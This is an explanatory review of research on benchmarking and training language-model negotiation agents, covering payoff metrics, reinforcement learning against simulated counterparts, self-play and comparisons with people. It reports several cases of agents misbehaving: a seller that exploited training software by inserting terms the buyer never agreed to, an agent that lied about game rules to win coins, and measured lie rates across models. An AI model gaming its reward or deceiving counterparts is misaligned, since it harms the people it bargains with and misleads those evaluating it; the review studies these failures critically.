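The researchers then tested whether an agent does better with extra information drawn from the opponent's earlier behaviour in the game. They ran new games with and without the information, and compared those in which the opponent had the target profile:

| Game | Games with information | Games without | Difference in percentile points | 95% interval |
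|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 17 | 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to +18.6 |
| Price negotiation | 50 | 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to +12.2 |
| Persuasion, first version | 46 | 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to +10.2 |
| Persuasion, second version | 93 | 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to +15.0 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the information helped. The study's description cites a large number, but the bargaining comparison uses only 38 games. With the same spread of results, confirming a difference of 2.5 points would take around 1,500 games.

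In a simulation with many more trials, the information changed the agent's choice of strategy in 10.5% of bargaining situations, but the average score fell slightly, from 15.44 to 15.35. The second version of the persuasion agent, which had the most promising live result, could also use the information to change its message or its decision to buy. In the first version, a different strategy could still produce the same message. An evaluator who measures only changes in strategy may therefore count changes that never reach the opponent.

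### Looking at how an agent bargained

Agents with similar payoffs may have bargained quite differently. *PieArena* found differences between models in deception, arithmetic and instruction-following that deal outcomes alone had hidden. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) raises the same concern about comparing people, language models and statistical models by surplus alone.

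*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* shows how process measures, which track an agent's beliefs and offers from turn to turn, can help explain a poor result. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. Neither agent, one agent or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with 100 games in each condition. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

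The paper's averages cover only completed deals. Multiplying them by the deal rate counts each failure as zero:

| Who had the list | Buyer, deals only | Seller, deals only | No deal | Buyer, all games | Seller, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

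When only the seller had the list, its deals got worse and the buyer's got better. But the buyer's advantage disappeared when the score included games that ended without agreement, and the two sides together did worse than with no information. The failure rates are uncertain, though. In a second experiment, agents without the list failed to agree in only 5% of games.

These outcomes don't show whether the seller misunderstood the buyer or understood but bargained badly. The paper therefore used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its private reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct. Informed sellers formed their beliefs more slowly, but they too did better than uninformed ones.

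Two further measures compare consecutive offers, with every term on a scale from 0 to 1. The first is the concession towards the other side:

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

Here Δ_f is the change in term f, and d_f is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. The second is the agent's own gain, averaged over its K most important terms:

g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

where θ_k is the weight the agent gives to term k, positive if it wants more of that term. Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and believes the buyer wants a lower price. If it cuts the price by 0.2 and raises the down payment by 0.3, the concession is 0.2 and its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.05. If it only cuts the price, its own gain is −0.1.

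When agents made a concession, their own gain from that turn was usually near zero or negative. They knew what the other side wanted and gave it away without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

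A negative own gain isn't always a mistake, because a seller who opens high and then lowers the price is bargaining normally. An agent may also concede first and get a concession in return several turns later. The measure would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for a competent negotiator.

The paper also tested a remedy: making agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before every offer. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%, and the average distance from the efficient deals hardly changed (0.053 to 0.058). Individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no better. Process measures are therefore good for diagnosing a problem, but when they improve, evaluators still need to check the payoffs.

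### MERIT, a score fitted to human preferences

Oh and colleagues argue that profit alone doesn't capture what people want from a negotiator. A buyer may prefer to pay more for the right camera than to get a bargain on the wrong one. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine kinds of market, with complications such as deception, a monopoly seller, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. In some, the buyer can choose among several products.

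Their score for buyers, MERIT, is a weighted sum of three parts:

MERIT = 1.01 · CS + 0.88 · NP + 1.10 · AR

- CS, consumer surplus, is (limit − price)/(limit − seller's cost).
- NP, negotiation power, is (opening price − price)/(opening price − seller's cost).
- AR, acquisition ratio, is the similarity between the product the buyer wanted and the one it bought, which a language model calculates from their descriptions.

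MERIT's weights come from a survey of 180 people on Mechanical Turk, who read pairs of negotiations between language models and chose the better one. MERIT scored the preferred negotiation higher about 80% of the time, compared with about 68% for profit and 50% for guessing. This is evidence that people care about more than profit. However, MERIT combines three parts with weights fitted to choices like these, which gave it an advantage over profit alone. The participants were also judging someone else's purchase, and they might choose differently when spending their own money.

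A more serious problem is that the formula can reward a deal even when the buyer would have done as well or better by walking away. A failed negotiation scores zero. Suppose a buyer can pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller opens at $550. If the buyer gets the right camera for $450, CS is 0.5, NP is 0.67 and AR is 1, for a total of 2.20. Paying the full $500 gains the buyer nothing over walking away, but still scores 1.40. Even a price of $520, which is over the buyer's limit, scores above zero.

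When there is only one product, AR is the same in every deal and adds 1.10 to the score for any agreement. A buyer who always paid its full limit for the right product would score at least 1.10 in any market. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sometimes failed to agree, averaged 1.04 across the nine markets. In a comparison like that of agents X and Y, MERIT penalizes failure heavily, and nothing in the survey establishes that the penalty matches the loss from a failed purchase.

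CS and NP also overlap, because both rise steadily as the price falls. AR depends on how similar the descriptions are rather than on the buyer's needs, so a camera with a nearly identical description could score well even if it lacked the one feature the buyer wanted.

Oh and colleagues used MERIT both to coach the agents and to score them. The coached agents estimated the seller's cost and calculated CS and NP before making an offer, so a higher MERIT score partly reflects how well they followed the coaching. With a single product, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 1.143 to 1.450, and its deal rate from 73.0% to 97.1%. Dividing each score by the deal rate gives 1.57 per deal before coaching and 1.49 after it, so the whole improvement came from closing more deals.

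A simple schedule of rising offers sometimes did better than coaching. With Gemini 3 Flash writing the messages, the schedule scored 2.116 against a DeepSeek seller, while the coached version scored 1.995, even though the schedule reached a deal in only 76.7% of negotiations. It also beat coaching when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the messages. With the other four models in that test, it did much worse than coaching, mostly because it reached so few deals.

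MERIT covers only buyers, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, and an evaluator must know the seller's cost to calculate it. Their appendix lists deal rates, average prices and profits, so a reader who disagrees with MERIT's weights can compare the agents on those figures instead.

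## Training an agent against a simulated counterpart

Researchers can also use the payoff that ranks agents to train them through reinforcement learning, as Lewis and colleagues did in 2017. After each game, a program computes the agent's payoff, and an algorithm uses that payoff to make the messages the agent sent more or less likely in the next game. This changes the model itself, unlike the written advice that Fu and colleagues gave their agents between games.

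Several recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares repeated plays of the same scenario. Suppose Ana plays one version of the $100 split four times and gets $60, $55, $35 and, after a failed negotiation, $10. Each game's credit is its difference from the $40 average, so the credits are +20, +15, −5 and −30, which the algorithm usually rescales. Training then makes every word Ana wrote in the first game more likely and every word she wrote in the last less likely. Ben's words are part of the conversation, but the algorithm doesn't train Ana to produce them.

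The credit is crude because it also makes a good opening offer in the failed game less likely. Such errors tend to average out over thousands of games. But if all four games end the same way, every credit is zero and Ana learns nothing from them.

Because a program computes the payoff, the agent can't raise its score by impressing a judge, but it can still do so by exploiting a weakness in the counterpart. Suppose the Ben used in training gives in to a repeated demand for $65 nine times out of ten, and Ana gets $10 when he doesn't. Repeating the demand earns her 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 10 = $59.50 on average, more than the $55 she could get from an offer that Ben always accepts. Training against this Ben therefore makes Ana stubborn. Against another Ben, who gives in only four times out of ten, repeating the demand earns her $32 on average.

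An agent overfits to its counterpart when it gets better against that one opponent without getting better at bargaining in general. The standard check is to test the agent against a held-out counterpart, one it never faced in training.

### Four sellers and two unfamiliar buyers

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, as sellers. Each game is a negotiation over a contract with seven to ten terms, some distributive, such as price, and some integrative. Each side's payoff runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The seller opens, and the two sides have twelve rounds to negotiate.

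The training buyers were GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of games and GPT-5.5 in the rest, and neither of them learned. The seller's reward was its payoff, or −0.3 without a deal, minus two small penalties:

0.05 · f + 0.05 · max(0, n − 9)/3

Here f is the fraction of the seller's messages that the software couldn't read, and n is the number of rounds. A deal reached in round 12 and worth 0.60 to the seller would earn a reward of 0.55. Even the worst contract earns more than no deal, so a seller can't learn from this reward when to walk away.

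Tabacof and Joglekar tested each version of the seller against two held-out buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Every version played the same 1,152 games, one for each combination of 64 sets of random draws, nine kinds of contract and two buyers. The table shows the average payoffs, counting a failed negotiation as −0.3. The last column comes from separate, shorter runs with three times the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model.

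| Seller | Before training | After training | Gain (95% interval) | After training at triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 (−0.019 to +0.021) | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 (+0.011 to +0.035) | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 (+0.052 to +0.075) | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 (+0.064 to +0.092) | 0.623 |

At the standard learning rate, larger models gain more from training. Small models may still be able to learn to negotiate, because tripling the learning rate helped both of them, even with about half as much training. The 2.3B model's overall score was flat, but its payoff per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496 while its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%.

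The study can't isolate the effect of model size because the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and the larger ones used more computation. No training run was repeated, so the intervals account for random variation in the test scenarios but not in training.

In the seller's role, the 12B model trained at the triple rate outscored both Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504), but so did the untrained 12B model (0.525). Tabacof and Joglekar didn't test a scripted seller, so we don't know how close a fixed offer would come to these scores.

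At the standard rate, the larger sellers' gains came mostly from the buyer. In games that ended in a deal both before and after training, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain for the 12B model and 93% for the 31B model, and the joint payoff hardly changed. At the triple rate, the buyer's loss was 55% and 48% of the gain, respectively, and the joint payoff rose by about 0.04 for both models. Two training runs can therefore produce similar scores for the seller but quite different results for the buyer.

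The larger sellers also changed how they opened. Training at the triple rate raised the share of games in which the 31B model named specific terms in its first message from 26% to 99.7%. These opening proposals would have been worth 0.757 to the seller, and the final deals were worth about 0.135 less. High openings may have improved the final terms, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the gain, which would require testing sellers with a fixed opening.

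One of the nine kinds of contract, a used-car sale, never appeared in training. In that test, gains at the standard rate ranged from −0.003 to +0.032, and only the 12B model's gain was distinguishable from zero. The test had just 128 games per seller, and Tabacof and Joglekar decided against a planned extension because of its cost. The evidence that training carries over to new kinds of contract is therefore weaker than the evidence that it carries over to new buyers.

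They also found that an earlier version of their test software had deleted the seller's written message before the buyer saw it and had given the seller only half the rounds it had in training. Correcting these and other errors changed scores by up to about 0.4, roughly five times the largest gain in the table.

### A gain against one buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar trained one more 2.3B seller at ten times the standard rate. It scored 0.473, slightly above the 0.460 of the triple-rate version, so an evaluator who looked only at the average might choose it. The gains over the untrained model, split by buyer, give a different impression:

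| Buyer | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +0.112 | +0.084 to +0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.012 | −0.040 to +0.017 |

The seller had not trained against either test buyer, but its whole gain came from GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the buyers used in training. The study tested only one buyer from each family, so Terra may have been easier to exploit for some other reason.

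The seller's messages had also deteriorated. More than half began with "I appreciate", and 92% contained a stray fragment of the code meant for the software. In failed games, the seller repeated the same refusal to concede, much like the stubborn agents that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% before training to 87.6%.

This seller had probably also learned to exploit the training software. If a seller added terms while accepting an offer, the training software put them into the contract, although the buyer had never agreed to them. The test software ignored added terms. This seller added terms in 56% of its acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers and those trained at the standard rate.

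In the validation games that ran during training, the seller scored 0.621 and the triple-rate version scored 0.408. In the test, the seller's lead shrank from 0.21 to 0.01. Anyone who chose between the two runs by validation score would have picked the worse negotiator.

A sound reward thus needs more than a program that calculates payoffs correctly. Tabacof and Joglekar call the frozen pool of buyers a second proxy, because it stands in for all the buyers the seller might meet later. A high learning rate doesn't always lead to this problem, though. The 31B seller trained at the triple rate did almost exactly as well against Claude Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.6-Terra.

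### A buyer trained to push for lower prices

The gains can be much larger when the agent starts out as a poor negotiator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and the two haggled over Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 for testing. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result. For a completed deal, the reward is

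(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. No deal earns 0, while an offer above the budget or in the wrong format ends the game with −1. If the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, every possible deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer does best by leaving.

The software also blocked any deal below the seller's cost, but the buyer could still learn how easily this particular seller concedes on prices above it.

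Liu and colleagues describe four phases of training. The buyer first learned to open very low, and soon many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers a little, and its deal rate recovered. From about the thirtieth of sixty training steps, it lowered its openings again, but it negotiated for longer and still closed about 90% of deals.

In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted. Liu and colleagues call this advanced persuasion, but the buyer was also bluffing, since it could have paid $26 more. They didn't test whether the wording or the low offers won the concession. An evaluator could test this by repeating the same offers with neutral messages.

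The average rewards show how much the result depends on the seller:

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | −0.274 |
| Begging persona | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 |
| Insulting persona | 0.499 | 0.126 | −0.158 |
| Unyielding persona | 0.117 | −0.001 | −0.369 |

The trained buyer did best in every row, including against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against, so it clearly learned something that carries over to other sellers. It probably also learned how hard it could bargain with its training partner in particular. Its deal rate fell from 92% against that seller to 75% against GPT-5.4, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's rate stayed between 91% and 92%.

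(The paper gives 0.408 both as the average reward against GPT-5.4 and as the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. If a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing, the two numbers can't be equal. The share may include the failures, in which case the buyer won about 54% of the surplus per deal.)

The unyielding seller refused nearly all offers, so a reward of 0.117 isn't necessarily a poor result. Still, the drop from 0.766 shows that the agent would earn much less against a seller who rarely gives way.

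*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by some of the same researchers, applies the method to a seller with several possible buyers and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Untrained models tended to focus on the highest bid so far instead of checking whether another buyer could pay more. The paper reports that the trained seller learned to probe the other buyers and this still worked with new budgets and bargaining styles.

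### When imitation and reinforcement pull apart

An agent can also learn by copying good negotiators before it learns from rewards. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate selected negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as a fixed counterpart, and kept o3-mini out of training to use as a test counterpart.

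The two stages had opposite effects. The surplus shares below cover only completed deals:

| Stage | 8B buyer's share vs. GPT-4.1 | 8B buyer's share vs. o3-mini | 14B seller's deal rate vs. GPT-4.1 | 14B seller's deal rate vs. o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement | 20.4% | 11.6% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

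Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, but the 14B seller held out too much. Before training, it won 39.4% of the surplus per deal against GPT-4.1, or 38% counting failed negotiations as zero. After imitation, sellers won between 51% and 68% per deal, but the 14B seller reached a deal only 49.3% of the time, so its average counting failures was at most 34%. The 8B buyer did benefit, because imitation also raised its deal rate against GPT-4.1 from 53.5% to 69.8%. Its average counting failures rose from 12% to 28%.

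When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller accepted losing deals with o3-mini in 4.0% of games before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the increase after reinforcement learning to the reward. Its bargaining part was the agent's share of the surplus after a profitable deal and 0 otherwise, so the agent earned 0 from that part whether it walked away from a bad offer or accepted a deal at a loss.

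The missing penalty is a good explanation for the losing deals, but it can't explain the whole decline. After imitation, the 8B buyer's average share against GPT-4.1 was 28%, counting failed negotiations. After reinforcement, it averaged 20.4% per completed deal, so its overall average would have been lower even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement made the buyer worse at earning the bargaining part of its reward, even against the counterpart it had trained with.

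The reward for valid commands and consistent offers, up to 1.5 points, may have outweighed the reward for the agent's share of the surplus, up to 1 point. The agent could therefore have raised its total reward while bargaining worse. Reporting each part of the reward separately during training would show whether this happened.

The three studies treat failures and losses quite differently:

| Study | No deal | Deal worse than no deal |
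|---|---|---|
| Tabacof and Joglekar | −0.3 | Impossible under the rules |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | Negative, down to −1 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues use the best of these rules for a price negotiation with real limits. Their buyer exceeded its budget in 10.4% of test games before training and in 0.1% afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues recommend a similar penalty for future work.

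On the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after their imitation stage, a gain that the average shares don't show. The buyer had apparently learned to scale its offers to the item's value. The imitation stage used neither test counterpart, so the gain can't come from overfitting to one of them.

### Self-play

An agent can also train against a copy of itself, so it doesn't need a stronger model. Liao and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and the books, hats and balls game. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself. The researchers kept the conversations with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process up to ten times.

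| Game | Played against | Score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | A copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The paper summarises these results as scores 14 to 17 times higher in self-play and 2.5 to 6 times higher with people. The multiples are large mainly because the starting scores were close to zero. The untrained model reached a deal with itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or submitted a split that contradicted the conversation. After training, it reached a deal in 96.4% of ordinary games against itself and 76.5% against people.

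The model didn't learn to bargain much harder against people. In the ordinary game, it scored about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after (average score divided by deal rate). Liao and colleagues found no positive relationship between the number of training rounds and the score per deal with people. They conclude that the model mostly learned to follow the rules and keep track of the game. Imitating 300 human conversations was about as useful as ten rounds of self-play and gave a score of 4.8 against people.

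Even so, the improvement carried over to people, unlike most of the reinforcement-learning gains that Lewis and colleagues had reported. Learning to submit valid, consistent proposals should help a model with almost any partner, whereas a trick that works on one counterpart might not work on another.

Self-play worked poorly when Liao and colleagues made the game strictly competitive, with each player's reward equal to the difference between the two scores. The model reached more deals with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, completed too few successful games to learn from in any version of the game.

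Agents can still improve by training on strictly competitive games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through self-play on several such games, including a small negotiation over five resources. The model's score in that negotiation rose from 15.6% to 33.2%. In a version with eight resources, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 5.5% to 31.0%, while a model trained by imitation reached only 8.7%. This test changed the size of the game but not its basic rules, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of negotiation.

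### Two agents that learn together

When both players keep learning, each can adapt to the other's bad habits. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained language models to buy and sell under partial information. Training only one role moved the price in that role's favour and lowered its rated honesty. When the buyer and seller learned together, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling in the middle, fewer games ended in a deal, and total welfare fell by up to 0.14 on the paper's normalised scale.

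Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied this problem in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other player. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests total more than ten, the software divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The players then see both hands and both requests.

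Players do best over many rounds by being honest and letting whoever has the winning hand take all ten coins. This produces 100 points a round, or an average of 50 per player. Within a single round, though, asking for all ten coins never lowers a player's payoff. If both players always do this, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or an average of 27.5 per player.

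Every model that Piche and colleagues tested learned to play greedily under ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained agents told each other their hands honestly, then both asked for all the coins. Rewarding each agent for the sum of both agents' payoffs produced cooperation, with an average payoff of 49.9. But the cooperative agents were easy to exploit, earning 17.5 against greedy agents that earned 50.6.

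An algorithm called Advantage Alignment did better. An advantage is the amount by which a move turned out better or worse than expected. Ordinary training credits a move with the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment credits the move in round t with

Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) · Aₖ

where B is the other player's advantage, the sum covers the agent's earlier rounds k, γ is a discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose a generous move costs the agent 1 and gains the other player 3, and let β and γ both be 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the move gets a credit of −1 + 3 × 2 = +5, so generosity becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the credit is −7 and generosity becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to treat the other player well when the game has gone well and to hold back when it hasn't.

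Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2 to the other side's 30.0, a much smaller loss than the cooperative agents had. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. It also needs both players' rewards during training, so it works only when the researchers control both sides.

Piche and colleagues then trained a new 7-billion-parameter agent against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The small agent learned to exploit the larger model. In some rounds where the agent held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the agent claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The program calculated the payoffs correctly, but the agent had learned a lie that would be unlikely to fool a person who knows the game.

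When the researchers repeated the experiment with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent as the counterpart, the new agent learned to cooperate because greedy play didn't earn it more. A counterpart that punishes bad behaviour can teach cooperation where a more capable but gullible model can't. This depends on repeated rounds with the same partner, because in a one-off sale neither side can punish or reward the other later.

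### Fixed, mixed or co-trained counterparts

| Training counterpart | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | The target stays still and others can repeat the run | The agent learns that model's weaknesses |
| Several different models | A habit has to work on more than one opponent | The agent may learn a compromise that suits nobody |
| A copy or partner that also learns | The opponent can improve with the agent | Both may settle into greed or private habits |

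A single fixed model is a reasonable counterpart for a first experiment. Bergemann and colleagues chose one partly because two agents that adapt to each other can drift into strange strategies. If the agent will later face many opponents, training it against a mix of dissimilar models is safer. Tabacof and Joglekar used two training buyers, both from OpenAI, and their most aggressively trained seller improved against only one of the buyers held out of training.

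Varying a single model's replies may also help. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents on service tasks with a simulated user. The agents earned higher rewards in training when the user's temperature was 0.1, which made its replies predictable, than when it was 1.0. The paper attributes this to agents exploiting the predictable replies while getting worse at the real task.

The proportions of the mix affect what the agent learns. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves that, in its two negotiation games, no single policy is best against every opponent. In the $100 split, for example, suppose Ana can make only one offer. Some Bens accept anything above $30, while others insist on half. Asking for $69 earns her $69 from the first kind and $10 from the second, while asking for $50 always earns $50. The high demand pays better if fewer than about 32% of the Bens insist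 on half. An agent trained on a mix with 20% of such Bens would learn to ask for $69, which is too much in a market where they make up 60%.

With more rounds, Ana can start high and use Ben's reply to work out which kind he is. She has a reason to learn to do this if she trains against a mixed pool of Bens, but not if she trains against a single fixed one.

Keeping earlier versions of the agent as opponents helps in co-training. In a game without messages, removing them lowered the Advantage Alignment agents' average from 111 to 83 points, about the level of purely greedy agents. Removing them made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split, and when Piche and colleagues used earlier versions without Advantage Alignment, the agents still became greedy.

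Training conditions should also match how the agent will be used. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained in isolated negotiations found far fewer partners once rival agents competed for the same demand. A second agent, trained among rivals, avoided that problem but failed because its inputs in the final tournament didn't match those in training. An isolated two-player test did not reveal either failure.

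Besides the counterparts used in training, the evaluator needs one group for choosing the learning rate and deciding when to stop training, and another reserved for the final test. Using the same group for both would favour whichever version of the agent happened to suit those opponents. The final test should include at least one model family absent from the other groups, a script that refuses to concede, and some games with no acceptable deal. If the agent will negotiate with people, the test should also include people, since Zhou and colleagues found that an agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with human customers.

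## Comparing the games with people and real trades

A good score in a simulated game is evidence of how well an agent bargains with that game's counterpart. Somebody who wants an agent to sell their bicycle also needs to know whether it would do as well against a person, and whether skill in a game leads to better deals when the agent represents someone with real belongings and tastes. Experiments with students, online volunteers and office workers partly answer these questions.

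### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* adapts cases from business-school negotiation courses, and its human players were students at the end of such a course. Each side has private values and a private disagreement payoff, and the two write to each other freely for up to six rounds. The students bargained with GPT-5 in two cases:

| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Price only | Several |
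| Students' role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Setting | In class | Take-home assignment |
| Planning software for GPT-5 | In half the sessions | Always |
| Sessions analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Students' share of the surplus | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |

The planning software makes the model keep track of what the other side seems to want and set goals for each round.

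With or without this software, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students in the property sale. The paper credits the model's own ability to claim value. But the students were always the sellers and never played this case against each other, so we don't know how a good human buyer would have done. If the case favours buyers, part of GPT-5's 60.3% came from being the buyer.

In the job offer, the students came out ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). *PieArena* concludes that trained students don't reliably outperform GPT-5, but GPT-5 didn't outperform them in this game either. The students had just received coaching on how to trade one issue for another, and they played at home, so the coaching, the setting or the case itself could explain why they did better than in the property sale.

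Both comparisons leave out failed negotiations, since the two shares add up to 100%. About 8% of all the property sessions and 7% of the job sessions ended without a deal.

Students also played each other in a third case, another job offer, where the researchers measured how much of the possible joint surplus each pair created. They compared 23 pairs of students with pairs of identical models:

| Pair | Without planning software | With planning software |
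|---|---|---|
| Two students | 87.4% | – |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the software, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students and the other three models did significantly worse. With it, none of the 13 models in the benchmark did significantly worse. These figures measure how well two similar agents find trades together. They don't predict what Claude Opus 4.5 and a person would achieve, because a person may explain their priorities less readily than a copy of the model does.

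The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also conflicts with the conclusion of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) that models don't negotiate better as they improve. That paper tested only four models, mostly on the prices they chose.

*PieArena* is good evidence that GPT-5 can do about as well as trained students when negotiating against them in short written exchanges. It is weaker evidence about people with more at stake, because the students played for course credit, feedback and a lottery prize. A family selling its home might hold out longer. The results also cover only one model, as do those in *GLEE*, where every person faced Gemini 1.5 Flash.

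### Lying and arithmetic

*PieArena* also had its 13 models play each other and examined how they reached their results. Language-model judges looked for lies without knowing who had written the messages, and the researchers checked the judges against human ratings. The lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The rates were often higher when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3% in cases with several issues and 50.4% in price haggling, while o4-mini's rates were 6.4% and 46.8%. The paper suggests that haggling over a price invites claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote or an urgent need for cash.

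Agents that lied more than their opponents also won slightly more. A difference of one standard deviation in lying was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. The link may not be causal, since agents that lie may also bargain harder in other ways. Even so, ranking agents by payoff alone could favour the less honest one, and the person using that agent would have to deal with the complaints.

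The differences in arithmetic were much larger. GPT-5.2 made no errors and GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, but GPT-4.1 was right only 5.4% of the time. Grok 3 was right 15.3% of the time and still had middling results, so a respectable payoff doesn't show that an agent can work out what a deal is worth. The planning software helped weaker models make better deals but made some of them worse at arithmetic. In cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because it had more text to keep track of.

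Some failures were formatting errors unrelated to bargaining. Only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's final records were in the required format, and the rest often failed because the model had added a remark to an otherwise correct record.

### Similar totals from different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared people with models in a trading game without conversation. The researchers recruited 216 people online and put them in groups of three. Each game had chips in two, three or four colours, and every player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values of between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours.

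On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accepted or rejected. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. The game ended after nine turns. Each person played two games and received their gain from one of the games in real money, plus a $4 fee.

The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian agent was a program that assigned a probability to every possible set of values the others might have, updated the probabilities after each response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. It accepted any trade that made it better off.

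The Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the maximum total gain, and the Gemini groups 42–45%. People and GPT-4o were close together, with 59% and 62% in the three-colour game. However, they got there with different offers:

- People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave.
- GPT-4o often gave many chips for a few, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies usually accepted.
- The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the others frequently refused.

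People's offers met with more rejections than GPT-4o's and fewer than the Bayesian agents'.

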